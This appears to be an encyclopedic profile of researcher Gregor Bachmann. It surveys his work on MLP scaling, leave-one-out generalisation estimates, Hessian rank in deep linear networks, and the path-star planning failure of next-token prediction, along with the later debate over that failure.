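# Gregor Bachmann: career and research in deep learning

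## Education, posts and collaborators

Gregor Bachmann is a deep learning researcher who took his doctorate at ETH Zurich and has since published from Apple. He studies how neural networks behave as they grow and what standard training fails to teach them. His best-known work is about language models. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argued that the standard method of training these models to predict one word at a time can stop them from learning to plan, even on a task with a very simple solution.

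### What the research is about

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It has layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its own parameters, adds the results, applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, and passes the output to the layer above. Each unit does only a simple calculation, so large networks have many of them. Llama-3.1-405B, a language model from Meta that Bachmann used in his research, has 405 billion parameters.

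Researchers set these parameters by training the network. They start from random values, run the network on examples and compute a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the right ones. If a network meant to recognise animals gives "cat" a low probability for a photograph of a cat, the loss on that photograph is high. An optimisation procedure then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times on more examples.

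A low loss on the training examples is easy to get and shows little, because a network with enough parameters can simply memorise them. Researchers want generalisation, meaning good performance on examples that the network did not see in training. Much of the theory of deep learning is about why very large networks generalise at all when they could just memorise their training examples.

Many different functions can fit the same training data equally well, just as many curves can pass through the same five points. *Inductive Bias of Neural Networks and Selected Applications* (2024), a doctoral thesis from ETH, defines inductive bias as the learning method's preference for one function among all those with a sufficiently small loss. Some of this preference comes from the network's design. An image network whose units each process a small patch of neighbouring pixels has a built-in assumption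 that nearby pixels are related. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the simplest deep network, lacks this assumption because every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, so it has to learn the regularities of images from data.

Language models are neural networks that work on text, which software first cuts into tokens, words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. This is next-token prediction. It looks like a modest skill, but the probability of any whole text breaks up into exactly such steps. For a text of three tokens,

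p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂),

where the bar means "given". So a model with perfect next-token probabilities would have the right probability for every possible text.

The training loss follows from this. It is the sum, over each position in a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. No human has to label anything, because the text itself contains the right answers.

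Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, call this recipe simple and scalable but say its training signal is limited to one step ahead. They also point to a mismatch between training and use. During training, the model always receives the correct earlier tokens (teacher-forcing). In use, it generates text one token at a time with its own earlier output as input (autoregressive inference), and that output may contain errors. Much of Bachmann's later research concerns either training or inference.

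### Zurich

Bachmann's first publication was *Constant Curvature Graph Convolutional Networks*, which he wrote with Gary Bécigneul and Octavian Ganea. The paper extends neural networks for graphs (sets of nodes joined by links) to curved spaces. It was first released in November 2019 and appeared in 2020 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences.

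Bachmann then moved to a different area, the theory of deep networks, for his doctorate in Thomas Hofmann's group. According to ELLIS Alicante's short biography, *Thomas Hoffmann* [sic], Hofmann earned a doctorate in computer science at Bonn in 1997, held posts at Brown University and TU Darmstadt, and joined Google in 2006 as a director of engineering. He left Google in early 2014 and has been a full professor at ETH since that April.

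ETH dates the thesis, *On the Interplay between Scale and Inductive Bias in Deep Learning*, to 26 May 2025. The examiners were Hofmann, Aurélien Lucchi, Nicolas Flammarion and Quanquan Gu. It is about what happens to neural networks as they grow and their designers build fewer assumptions into them. Its four parts correspond to four papers Bachmann published between 2021 and 2024, on a network's random starting values, a way of estimating generalisation, very large MLPs, and next-token prediction. Lucchi co-authored the paper on estimating generalisation.

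### Meta and Apple

Before he finished the doctorate, Bachmann interned at Meta GenAI, the company's generative AI group. According to a footnote in *Judge Decoding* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2025), a January 2025 paper on making large language models generate text faster, he did the work during the internship. He listed both Meta and ETH as affiliations and gave an ETH address for correspondence. The footnote gives no dates, but at least part of the internship must have fallen in 2024, because the experiments used Llama 3.1, which Meta released that year, and the paper came out the following January.

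*FlexiDiT* (2025), on generating images and video with less compute, appeared a month later, with Sotiris Anagnostidis as first author and Bachmann as second. It has the same nine authors as *Judge Decoding*, plus Yeongmin Kim. Both papers have a note about an internship at Meta GenAI, so they probably came from the same internship.

Bachmann's move to Apple is harder to date. He was still using his ETH address in January 2025. By 26 February 2026 he was at Apple, the only affiliation listed in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which gives his Apple email address as the contact. That paper examines which parts of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out, help it reach the right answer. *Thinking into the Future*, also from Apple, followed in March and proposes a training method in which the model computes several steps ahead internally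 before committing to the next token.

The latest record of his post, from April 2026, is Apple's *International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) 2026* (2026), the company's programme for that conference in Rio de Janeiro. It lists the chain-of-thought paper as a poster on 23 April and the training paper at a workshop on 27 April about reasoning that models do without writing it out. The programme gives outside institutions in brackets after people's names, such as "ETH Zurich" for Lorenzo Noci. Bachmann's name has no such bracket, and the programme also lists him among the Apple researchers who reviewed papers for the conference.

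He has left little in public apart from the research itself, and there is no known statement by him on AI risk or governance.

### Papers and co-authors

The *Bachmann, Gregor* page of ML Anthology, an online index of machine learning papers, lists 25 publications from 2020 to 2026. Three works, including the next-token paper, appear twice because they were presented at a workshop, a smaller meeting attached to a conference, and then published at a conference proper. That leaves 22 distinct works. The index lacks *Thinking into the Future* and *Multi-CLIP*, a 2023 paper on answering questions about three-dimensional scenes that the CSAuthors database lists under *Gregor Bachmann*. These bring the total to at least 24.

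Of the 22 papers in the index, 15 appeared in the main programme of ICML, ICLR or NeurIPS, the three conferences that publish most of the field's prominent work. Five appeared only at workshops. Bachmann is first author on eight of the 22. He is listed last, usually the senior author's position in this field, on a few of the later papers, including *Interpolated-MLPs*, a four-author workshop paper from 2024. He was probably supervising younger researchers by then, though author order is weak evidence for that.

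Hofmann co-authored 16 of the 22 papers, all between 2021 and 2024. The exceptions are the graph paper, *Interpolated-MLPs*, the paper with Vaishnavh Nagarajan, and the work from Meta and Apple.

Most of Bachmann's theoretical work outside the thesis was with Noci. Their collaboration began in 2021 with two papers on Bayesian neural networks, which use a probability distribution over the parameters instead of one fixed value for each. Kevin Roth and Sebastian Nowozin co-authored both. One paper dealt with the cold posterior effect, the puzzle that these networks often predict better when researchers artificially sharpen the distribution than when they leave it as the theory prescribes. Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann returned to the puzzle in 2022, in a paper on the altered copies of training images that researchers add to enlarge a dataset.

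In 2023 the two turned to ordinary networks. With various co-authors they studied memorisation, and then whether one trained network's parameters can be moved in a straight line to another's without the loss rising. A 2024 workshop paper was about grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Noci was then first author of *Thinking into the Future*, having done the work while at Apple.

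Anagnostidis co-wrote eight of the 22 works, more than anyone except Hofmann. Their partnership was the more experimental one. It started in 2023 with the memorisation paper, which Noci also co-wrote. That year they also published the study of very large MLPs that became part of the thesis, and worked with Felix Sarnthein on networks that learn by imitating another network with random, untrained parameters. In 2024 they published a paper on how to use a fixed computing budget when the shape of the model can change during training. Another paper from that year, with Dimitri von Rütte as first author, was about steering a language model by altering its activations, the numbers that its layers compute to produce an output. One of their two papers from Meta is about language models, and the other is about generating images and video.

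Bachmann has one listed project with each of two other collaborators, Sidak Pal Singh and Nagarajan. Singh was first author of a 2021 paper with Bachmann and Hofmann on the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around a given setting of the parameters. Singh's profile at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems lists a doctorate under Hofmann and Bernhard Schölkopf on the structure of deep networks and its effect on generalisation. Nagarajan was at Google Research and Bachmann was still at ETH when they wrote the next-token paper, marking their contributions as equal. Hofmann is not an author of that paper, which is unusual for Bachmann's papers of those years.

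Early in his theory work, in 2021, Bachmann published with Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann on uniform convergence, a classical technique for proving that a trained model will generalise, and on a known case in which the technique fails. Moosavi-Dezfooli and Moin Nabi are also co-authors of both Apple papers from 2026.

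## Doctoral research on scale and inductive bias

Neural networks have improved largely because they have grown, and as they grew, designers removed much of the structure they used to build in. Researchers once made a separate architecture for each kind of data, but many now use the Transformer, the general-purpose design behind most language models, for nearly everything. Bachmann's thesis, *On the Interplay between Scale and Inductive Bias in Deep Learning*, is about which built-in assumptions scale makes unnecessary and which failures remain however large the network gets.

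The background to Bachmann's doctoral thesis is the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 observation that general methods that use more computation tend to overtake methods with built-in human knowledge. Bachmann found that the lesson held up surprisingly well for the architecture of image networks. It held up less well for the training objective, and the thesis ends by describing a planning failure in next-token prediction that scale does not fix.

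### Outputs before training

The thesis begins with networks before training, when their weights are random. In *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021), Noci, Bachmann and colleagues derived the exact distribution of such a network's output for one fixed input. Earlier work had shown that this distribution becomes a bell curve as the layers become infinitely wide. Kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are, is 3 for a bell curve and 3((m+5)/m)^(L−1) for a network with L layers of finite width m. At width 100, the formula gives about 4.7 for 10 layers and 33 for 50 layers, but at width 1,000 it gives only 3.8 for 50 layers. Depth therefore makes extreme outputs more common unless width grows with it. Jacob Zavatone-Veth and Cengiz Pehlevan independently derived similar results at about the same time.

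### Leaving out one example at a time

Researchers usually measure generalisation on a test set of examples kept out of training. This works in practice but gives theorists little to calculate with, and the classical bounds are often too loose to be useful for deep networks. In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan, later Bachmann's co-author, and Zico Kolter suggested the leave-one-out error as a possible substitute. Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi took up the idea in *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* (2022).

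Leave-one-out cross-validation trains a model on all but one of the training examples and measures its error on the one left out. It repeats this for every example in the dataset, and the average of these errors estimates the test error without any extra data. But each example needs its own training run, so a dataset of a million images would require a million runs.

For one family of models there is a shortcut. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to each training input, and the function that scores the similarity is the kernel. Let K be the table of scores between all pairs of training examples, y the list of labels, I the identity matrix, and λ the strength of a penalty on complicated fits. If f₋ᵢ is the model trained without example i, its error on that example is

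yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = [(K + λI)⁻¹y]ᵢ / [(K + λI)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.

The right side of the formula can be computed by inverting one matrix for the full dataset, so no retraining is needed. For two examples with labels 3 and 2, a similarity of 2 to themselves and 1 to each other, and no penalty, the formula gives left-out errors of 2 and 0.5. A direct calculation confirms the first error. A model trained only on the second example predicts 1 for the first, half of the second example's label, which is 2 below the true value of 3.

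The right-hand side also equals the ordinary training error on example i divided by 1 − Aᵢᵢ, where Aᵢᵢ is how much the prediction for example i changes when its label increases by one. A model that relies heavily on that label will have a small training error there, and the division corrects for this. The statistician Mervyn Stone published the formula for a single output in 1974. Bachmann and colleagues added a version for classification accuracy and worked out the case of no penalty, which is common in deep learning.

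A result that Arthur Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 connects neural networks to kernel regression. In a very wide network with a small learning rate, each parameter moves only slightly during training, so the output stays almost linear in the parameters and training on squared error amounts to kernel regression. The kernel compares two inputs by how sensitive the output is to each parameter at each input. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays fixed throughout training, and the leave-one-out formula applies exactly.

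In experiments with an infinitely wide five-layer network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10), the estimate followed the test error closely from about 500 training examples and almost matched it at 20,000. It also stayed close to the test error as the researchers replaced more of the training labels with random ones, once they had adjusted the formula to score predictions against the true labels.

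The estimate also reproduces double descent, in which test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak at the size where the model can just fit every training example, and then falls again. Bachmann and colleagues tested networks with random, frozen parameters in every layer except the last. With 5,000 training images, both the test error and the leave-one-out error peaked at a width of about 5,000. The leave-one-out error peaks there because the denominators in its formula become the squares of n numbers, and these squares add up to one. Some of the squares are almost certain to be tiny, and dividing by them gives enormous errors. The proof assumes that the kernel's main directions (its eigenvectors) are random, but it assumes nothing about the labels.

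The most practical test used four standard image networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers retrained only the last layer, using 10,000 CIFAR10 images. For ResNet18, a small convolutional network, the estimated accuracy was 67.5% and the test accuracy was 67.2%. The largest gap between estimated and test accuracy for any of the networks was 1.2 percentage points.

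In all these tests the features below the last layer were fixed, or the network was so wide that they hardly changed. An ordinary network learns its features from the data, so removing an example would change the kernel too, and the formula would no longer be exact. The estimate seems to have had little direct follow-up. *Understanding Generalization via Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information* (2022) connects the leave-one-out error to another type of generalisation bound, but does not test the estimate on fully trained networks.

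### Multi-layer perceptrons on images

An MLP is a poor choice for images, which made it a good test of the bitter lesson. A convolutional network slides a small filter across the picture, so it processes neighbouring pixels together and uses the same parameters everywhere. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and processes them with shared parameters. An MLP receives the picture as one long list of numbers. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would make a convolutional network perform much worse but would not affect how well an MLP learns.

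A second reason to try it was that theorists had proved most of their results about MLPs, but nobody knew whether MLPs behaved like the networks people used. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) wrote in *Scaling MLPs* that they knew of no published result for an MLP on ImageNet, the field's standard benchmark.

They trained MLPs with 9 million to 124 million parameters on ImageNet21k, a set of about 12 million images in 11,000 categories, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The networks had some modern additions, such as connections that carry a block's input past the block, but nothing specific to images. All the experiments ran on a single graphics processor. One pass through the data took the largest model about 450 seconds, so the full 800 passes would take around 100 hours. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on smaller benchmarks, with these accuracies in per cent:

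| Network | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, no pre-training | 75.4 | 50.4 | 31.2 | 31.7 |
| ResNet18, no pre-training | 93.2 | 75.6 | 68.9 | 69.7 |
| MLP, pre-trained | 94.2 | 80.0 | 69.9 | 43.3 |
| MLP, pre-trained, average over 100 crops | 95.5 | 82.6 | 73.1 | 51.5 |

The paper's headline figures of about 95% on CIFAR10 and 82% on CIFAR100 come from the last row, where the network classifies 100 random crops of each test image and averages the results. The third, 58%, is for ImageNet ReaL, a relabelled version of ImageNet that accepts any object in the picture as a correct answer. Without the crops, the ImageNet ReaL figure was 48.6%. These 2023 results came from a deliberately weak architecture and were well below the best scores of the time.

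Pre-training helped the MLP enormously, but the comparison with ResNet18 is uneven because the MLP had seen 12 million extra images, while ResNet18 had only the benchmark's own training set, though at full resolution. The paper reports no convolutional network or transformer with the same pre-training. The table supports the conclusion that, with enough extra data, an MLP can match a small convolutional network that lacks that data, although on ImageNet the MLP still trailed by 18 points.

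Bachmann and colleagues also varied the amount of compute used to train the MLP, and found that error fell along a smooth power law, as it does for modern architectures. The optimal number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.35, and the optimal number of examples as compute to the power 0.65. With 100 times the compute, an MLP should therefore have about 5 times the parameters and 20 times the examples, whereas the usual answer for transformers is about 10 times each. The MLP needs the extra examples to make up for its weaker inductive bias.

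It also needed data augmentation, the practice of training on flipped, cropped and blended copies of the images. A 74-million-parameter MLP that trained on all 12 million images without augmentation reached only 69.9% on CIFAR10 after fine-tuning, compared with 75.4% for an MLP that trained on CIFAR10 alone with augmentation. The altered copies teach the network that a shifted or mirrored cat is still a cat, which is human knowledge about images that enters through the data instead of the architecture. The claim that scale makes up for missing inductive bias therefore needs qualifying, since the paper itself describes augmentation as an indirect form of bias.

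The results were mixed on whether theorists can use MLPs as a stand-in for modern networks. MLPs are a reasonable choice in that they followed the same kind of scaling law and their features transferred well to new tasks. But they did better with larger batch sizes (the number of examples used for each parameter update), whereas convolutional networks tend to do worse. Theoretical conclusions about batch size in MLPs may therefore not apply to modern networks.

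Later research supports part of the conclusion. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) found that MLPs could match Transformers at inferring a rule from examples in their input, and did better on some relational tasks. The paper predicts that architectures with a stronger bias will do better when data is scarce. Bachmann studied the low-compute case in *Interpolated-MLPs* (2024), which mixes fixed weights from a convolutional network into an MLP to give it some of that network's structure.

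The broader idea that structure stops mattering at scale has less support. Some networks have a symmetry built in. For example, when a molecule rotates, the forces that the network predicts rotate with it. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024) compared transformers with and without such symmetry and found a similar advantage for the symmetric one at every compute budget tested. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks on up to 34 million molecules and found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with compute. Rewarding an ordinary network for respecting the symmetry did not have the same effect. One likely reason for the difference from images is that rotational symmetry is an exact law for molecules, while the assumptions in a convolutional network are only roughly true of photographs.

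Theoretical work from October 2026 also complicates the account of convolution. In *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, Mori and Weber (2026) analysed a simplified task whose labels come from a small convolutional network. They compared a network that shares its parameters across P positions with one that covers the same regions but learns separate parameters for each. When the positions are statistically independent, sharing makes learning exactly P times faster. Correlations between positions, which natural images have, can reduce this advantage. With learning rates tuned to the length of training, the network without sharing did better early on and the convolutional one did better later. This is the reverse of what one might expect if built-in structure helps most at the start, but the convolutional assumption is exactly right for this task, so more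 data never reveals an error in it.

### Redundant parameters

*Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann, 2021) uses the curvature of the loss to study how many of the parameters added as a network grows have a distinct effect. The paper is separate from the thesis. Singh and Bachmann contributed equally. According to a footnote, Singh found an early form of the main formula and proved most of the theorems, while Bachmann found the formula's final form empirically, proved a result about training and ran essentially all the final experiments.

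The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The entry in row i, column j is the rate at which the loss's slope for parameter i changes as parameter j changes. The Hessian's rank is the number of independent directions in which a small move changes the slope. The loss has no second-order curvature in the remaining directions.

The analysis is for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear function between them. Let M be the total number of hidden units, L the number of layers of parameters, K the number of outputs, r the number of independent input dimensions, and q the smallest of r, K and the hidden widths. Then, at random starting values,

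rank = 2qM − Lq² + q(r + K).

A network with 10 independent inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and 2 outputs has 11,200 parameters. With q = 2, M = 200 and L = 3, the rank is 800 − 12 + 24 = 812, about 7% of the number of parameters. Doubling the width of both hidden layers increases the number of parameters to 42,400 but the rank only to 1,612, because the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width while the rank grows linearly.

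Once training reaches the best possible fit, one of the Hessian's two components vanishes and the rank in this example drops to 20. This matches the size of the table of 20 numbers by which the whole network multiplies its 10 inputs to get 2 outputs. It also agrees with Mulayoff and Michaeli's 2020 proof that the rank at a global minimum equals the number of inputs times the number of outputs, whatever the depth. *The Expected Loss of Preconditioned Langevin Dynamics Reveals the Hessian Rank* (2024) uses this result as a benchmark.

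So linear networks contain a great deal of redundancy. For instance, doubling one layer's parameters and halving the next layer's leaves the output unchanged. But nobody could simply delete the other 10,388 parameters in the example, because the flat directions are mostly combinations of many parameters, and the rank describes only the area around one setting of the parameters. The extra parameters may also make the network easier to train.

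Singh and colleagues proved only an upper bound, which is 816 in the example. They found the exact formula by computing complete Hessians for small networks, and the formula held in their tests across widths, depths and datasets.

The larger gap is between linear networks and the non-linear ones used in practice. Non-linear functions introduce many tiny non-zero curvatures, so the exact rank is higher, but the linear formula still predicted the number of non-negligible curvatures. In a network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, keeping only the predicted number of directions reproduced the Hessian with an error of 0.002%. The proven result for non-linear networks is much weaker. With one hidden layer and a common type of non-linearity, the number of flat directions at a minimum is at least the number of active hidden units. For a network with 10 inputs, 100 active hidden units and 2 outputs,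 that guarantees only 100 flat directions among 1,200 parameters.

Follow-up work has extended the result, mainly for linear networks. *The Hessian perspective into the Nature of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) found the same pattern in convolutional networks, where the rank grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters for very large networks. In *Depth, Not Data* (2026), Deng, Liao and colleagues used the paper's decomposition of the Hessian to study the sizes of the curvatures as well as their number. They proved that the curvatures of deep linear networks split into a few large values and many small ones even when the data is perfectly balanced, and that the ratio between the large and small values grows in proportion to the number of layers. Other researchers had attributed this split to imbalances in the data.

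## Why next-token training can fail to teach planning

In the paper behind the last part of the thesis, Bachmann and Nagarajan shared critics' worry that language models plan badly, but thought the usual explanation, that the models produce one token at a time, missed a deeper problem.

### Compounding errors

The usual argument is that errors compound. If a model gets each token wrong 1% of the time, the chance that a 200-token answer is entirely right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

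This argument concerns autoregressive inference, where the model builds on its own earlier output. It assumes that training has already produced a very good predictor, one that is right 99% of the time when the tokens so far are correct. Such a model has learned a good plan but occasionally slips while carrying it out. Software that checks the answer and backtracks after a slip might be enough to correct these slips.

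An accurate next-token predictor exists for any kind of text, but training may fail to find it. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued that for some tasks teacher-forcing, which always supplies the correct earlier tokens, leaves the model with a very inaccurate predictor, even on new problems of exactly the kind it trained on. Checking software cannot then recover the plan, because the model never learned one.

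### The path-star task

Their test case is a graph in which several paths of equal length lead out from a central node. The model receives a shuffled list of the links, plus the start and the goal, and has to write out the path from start to goal. Suppose the paths are 7-3-9-12 and 7-4-1-8, the start is 7 and the goal is 8. The links might appear as 1→8, 7→3, 9→12, 4→1, 7→4, 3→9. The correct answer is 7, 4, 1, 8.

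The problem is easy to solve by working backwards from the goal, 8. The only link into 8 comes from 1, and the only link into 1 comes from 4, which is next to the start, 7. Working forwards, the first step is a choice between 3 and 4, and the links out of 7 don't show which is right.

Under teacher-forcing, the model already has 7 and 4 as input when it predicts the third node. Without planning, it can look up the only link that starts at 4 and output 1, then do the same from 1 to get 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

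The cheat fails for 4 because two links start at 7. This is the only token that requires planning, and Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the indecipherable token. The rest of the answer could have helped the model learn to predict it, because 1 and 8 are intermediate results of the backward search. But once the model can predict those by lookup, their loss is close to zero and they no longer affect training much, so the model has to learn the whole search from a single token.

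Bachmann and Nagarajan explain why this is hard by counting the possible procedures. Suppose finding the first step takes l operations in a row, and the model could use any of |C| candidate operations for each. One candidate might be "find this node in the list and take the node that links to it", and others might take a token from somewhere else in the list. There are then |C|^l possible procedures. With 10 candidates, that is 10,000 for four operations and 10²⁰ for 20. If one wrong operation makes the answer no better than a guess, a nearly correct procedure gets the same loss as one that is entirely wrong. Training then can't build on partial progress and has to search through all the combinations.

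The conclusion depends on these assumptions. If the model tends to repeat the same operation at every step, it has only 10 options to try, however long the path is. Earlier training on path-finding could also point it to the right procedure, and a transformer may be able to combine links in parallel instead of following them one by one. Bachmann and Nagarajan list these exceptions and say they have not formally proved their conclusion. In a related result, Hu, Ahn and colleagues later proved in *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) that once a model has perfected the cheat, learning the right path is at least as hard as learning parity. Learning parity means learning to tell whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, which is notoriously hard for gradient-based training.

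### What the experiments found

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 random graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. GPT-Mini was a 12-layer transformer that they trained from scratch. GPT-2 Large was a 36-layer pretrained transformer from OpenAI. The third model, Mamba, has a recurrent design instead of a transformer's, so a shared failure would point to the training method. These are the accuracies for GPT-2 Large in per cent, with the start included in the number of nodes:

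| Training | 2 paths, 5 nodes | 2 paths, 20 nodes | 5 paths, 5 nodes | 10 paths, 5 nodes | 20 paths, 5 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of path | 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Standard | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| First step only | 50.2 | 50.4 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |
| Reversed answer | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Teacherless | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |

With standard training, all three models, including GPT-Mini and Mamba, had an accuracy of about 1/d on graphs with d paths, which is no better than guessing. Yet they fit their training data perfectly, except on the 20-path graphs, where they struggled to fit it at all. The models trained from scratch made up to 500 passes through the data, in case they began to generalise late in training.

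To expose the cheat, the researchers gave each trained model a random neighbour of the start as its first step and let it continue. On graphs with up to 10 paths, the models followed that neighbour's path to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. When GPT-Mini received the correct first step, it made very few mistakes even on paths of 40 nodes, so compounding errors were not the problem.

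The "first step only" row tests whether the cheat interferes with learning the first step. Here the model had to predict only that step, so it could not cheat, but it still did no better than guessing. This fits the explanation that the cheat harms learning by using up the supervision from the later tokens.

When the answers are reversed, the model writes 8, 1, 4, 7, and each step is a lookup. The near-perfect scores show that the models can learn each step of the backward search. They are weaker evidence that a model could learn to do the whole search internally before writing anything, as the forward version requires.

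Teacherless training provides better evidence that training on later tokens can teach a model the first step. It replaces the correct earlier tokens with identical placeholders, so the model cannot use them to cheat and has to predict the whole path from the graph alone. With this training, GPT-2 Large solved most of the graphs, and its accuracy rose first on the later nodes, as one would expect if it was working backwards from the goal. But GPT-Mini solved only the smallest graph and Mamba solved none, mostly because they could not fit the training data. Almost all of this evidence therefore comes from one pretrained model.

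Bachmann and Nagarajan also found that GPT-Mini needed fewer examples to learn three-digit addition with teacherless training than with standard training. They conjectured that the failure of standard training could extend to story-writing. In their example, a hero's friend turns traitor and later proves to be a double agent. A writer has to plan that twist before writing the betrayal. A model in training is given the backstory and the betrayal when it predicts the resolution, so it might fit the resolution by simple deduction and never learn to prepare for it. They did not test this and said it was unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text generation.

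### Disagreement about the cause

Arvid Frydenlund of the University of Toronto has contested the explanation in two papers. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (2024), Frydenlund reproduced the failure and then changed the task. When the links of each path stayed in order and the question came before the graph, a small transformer learned the task with ordinary teacher-forcing in every run. That version has its own shortcut, because the first node always appears a fixed distance before the goal in the list. When the links were fully shuffled, the model that succeeded consistently let each token draw on the tokens before and after it. Language models usually let each token draw only on earlier ones. Frydenlund concluded that shuffling, overfitting and this one-way design all contribute to the failure.

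The second paper, Frydenlund's *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), went further. It got one-way models to learn the shuffled task with ordinary teacher-forcing after small changes to the data, such as mixing paths of different lengths or picking the goal from anywhere along the path instead of always using the end. Both changes leave the cheat available, so the cheat alone cannot explain the failure. They add easier versions of the same problem, such as a goal two links away, from which the model can build up to harder ones. Frydenlund also found that models mostly failed to match the first node of each path with its last, even when there was no path to choose. They learned the full task in only 4 of 80 such runs. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in piecing together shuffled links, which is arguably not planning.

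Frydenlund called the claim about next-token prediction "unfounded, or at least extremely limited", but that seems too strong. None of the fixes scaled to larger graphs, and training used 100 million samples. In a set-up close to Bachmann and Nagarajan's original, picking the goal at random worked in only 3 of 20 runs.

Bachmann and Nagarajan agree with Frydenlund that the first step is very hard to learn without help from intermediate steps, but they disagree about how often ordinary training provides that help. Bachmann and Nagarajan used graphs of one fixed size, which removes that help. Real text mixes easy and hard problems of many lengths, so Frydenlund is probably closer to the truth about everyday language, though neither side tested this on natural text.

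Nagarajan's later work narrows the claim in another way. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had models memorise the links of one huge graph during training instead of reading a new graph in each prompt. Next-token training then worked on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Models found the first step of paths they had never seen in full with up to 100% accuracy, even when the first step was the only part of the path they trained on. The models had given similar internal representations to nodes on the same path, so they could match the goal to the right first node in one comparison instead of tracing the links. In the same study, models still failed when the graph was in the prompt.

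### Remedies

Other researchers have accepted the diagnosis and changed what the model has to predict. The Belief State Transformer of Hu and colleagues processes a text from both ends and learns to predict the token after a given beginning and the token before a given ending. It solved the task on all three graph shapes they tried, including one with two paths of 20 nodes, on which teacherless training failed. Without the backward part, it did no better than guessing. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% accuracy on every path-star graph tested by training the model to predict its own next internal state.

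Results are less consistent for multi-token prediction, in which a model predicts several upcoming tokens at once. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) analyses how it succeeds on small star graphs. But in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), multi-token prediction failed on star graphs with five paths of length five, while training a model to predict the order of the upcoming tokens gave perfect accuracy. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several rounds, also reach near-perfect accuracy on star graphs, though their training is unstable.

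A high score on this task is weak evidence of whether a method would make a better general language model. Frydenlund argues that the task is unsuitable for comparing planning methods because small changes make it learnable.

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, applied the argument to tasks with many right answers. In one, the model learns from triples that list two children and then their parent, and has to produce new valid triples. The natural approach is to choose the parent first, although it comes last. But a next-token model can look up the parent from the two children, so training does little to make it plan the parent in advance. It then has to learn pair by pair which children belong together. With 100 parents of 10 children each, that means learning on the order of 10,000 pairs instead of 1,000 parent-child links.

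A 2-billion-parameter model produced nearly five times as many new, valid answers on this task and a similar one with teacherless training as with next-token training. Next-token training did not break down, so the problem here is inefficiency. In a first test on real text, which involved summarising news articles, larger models showed only a slight gain in diversity. Nagarajan and colleagues also point out that multi-token methods can harm models of around 300 million parameters.

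### Larger models and written reasoning

*On the Interplay between Scale and Inductive Bias in Deep Learning* states in its abstract that the planning abilities of next-token predictors can be limited "no matter the scale". The experiments could not establish this because they used GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, and did not test very large models, which the paper lists as a limitation.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) provides the most direct test. The researchers trained each model on paths of a single length and asked only for the first node, the problem that remains once a model has learned the cheat. The path 7-4-1-8 has three steps, and most of Bachmann and Nagarajan's graphs had four-step paths. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned three-step paths but not four-step ones. Qwen2.5-7B, over 4,000 times larger, also stopped at three. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o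 reached five. GPT-5.4 reached seven with its written reasoning switched off, though the researchers could only prompt it with examples, not train it.

So scale does overcome the failure on the four-step paths where GPT-2 Large was guessing, and "no matter the scale" is wrong if it refers to those. The claim holds up better if it means that some limit remains. Every model had a limit, and enormous increases in size moved it by only a few steps, even on a lenient measure that required a model only to beat chance detectably for at least one number of paths.

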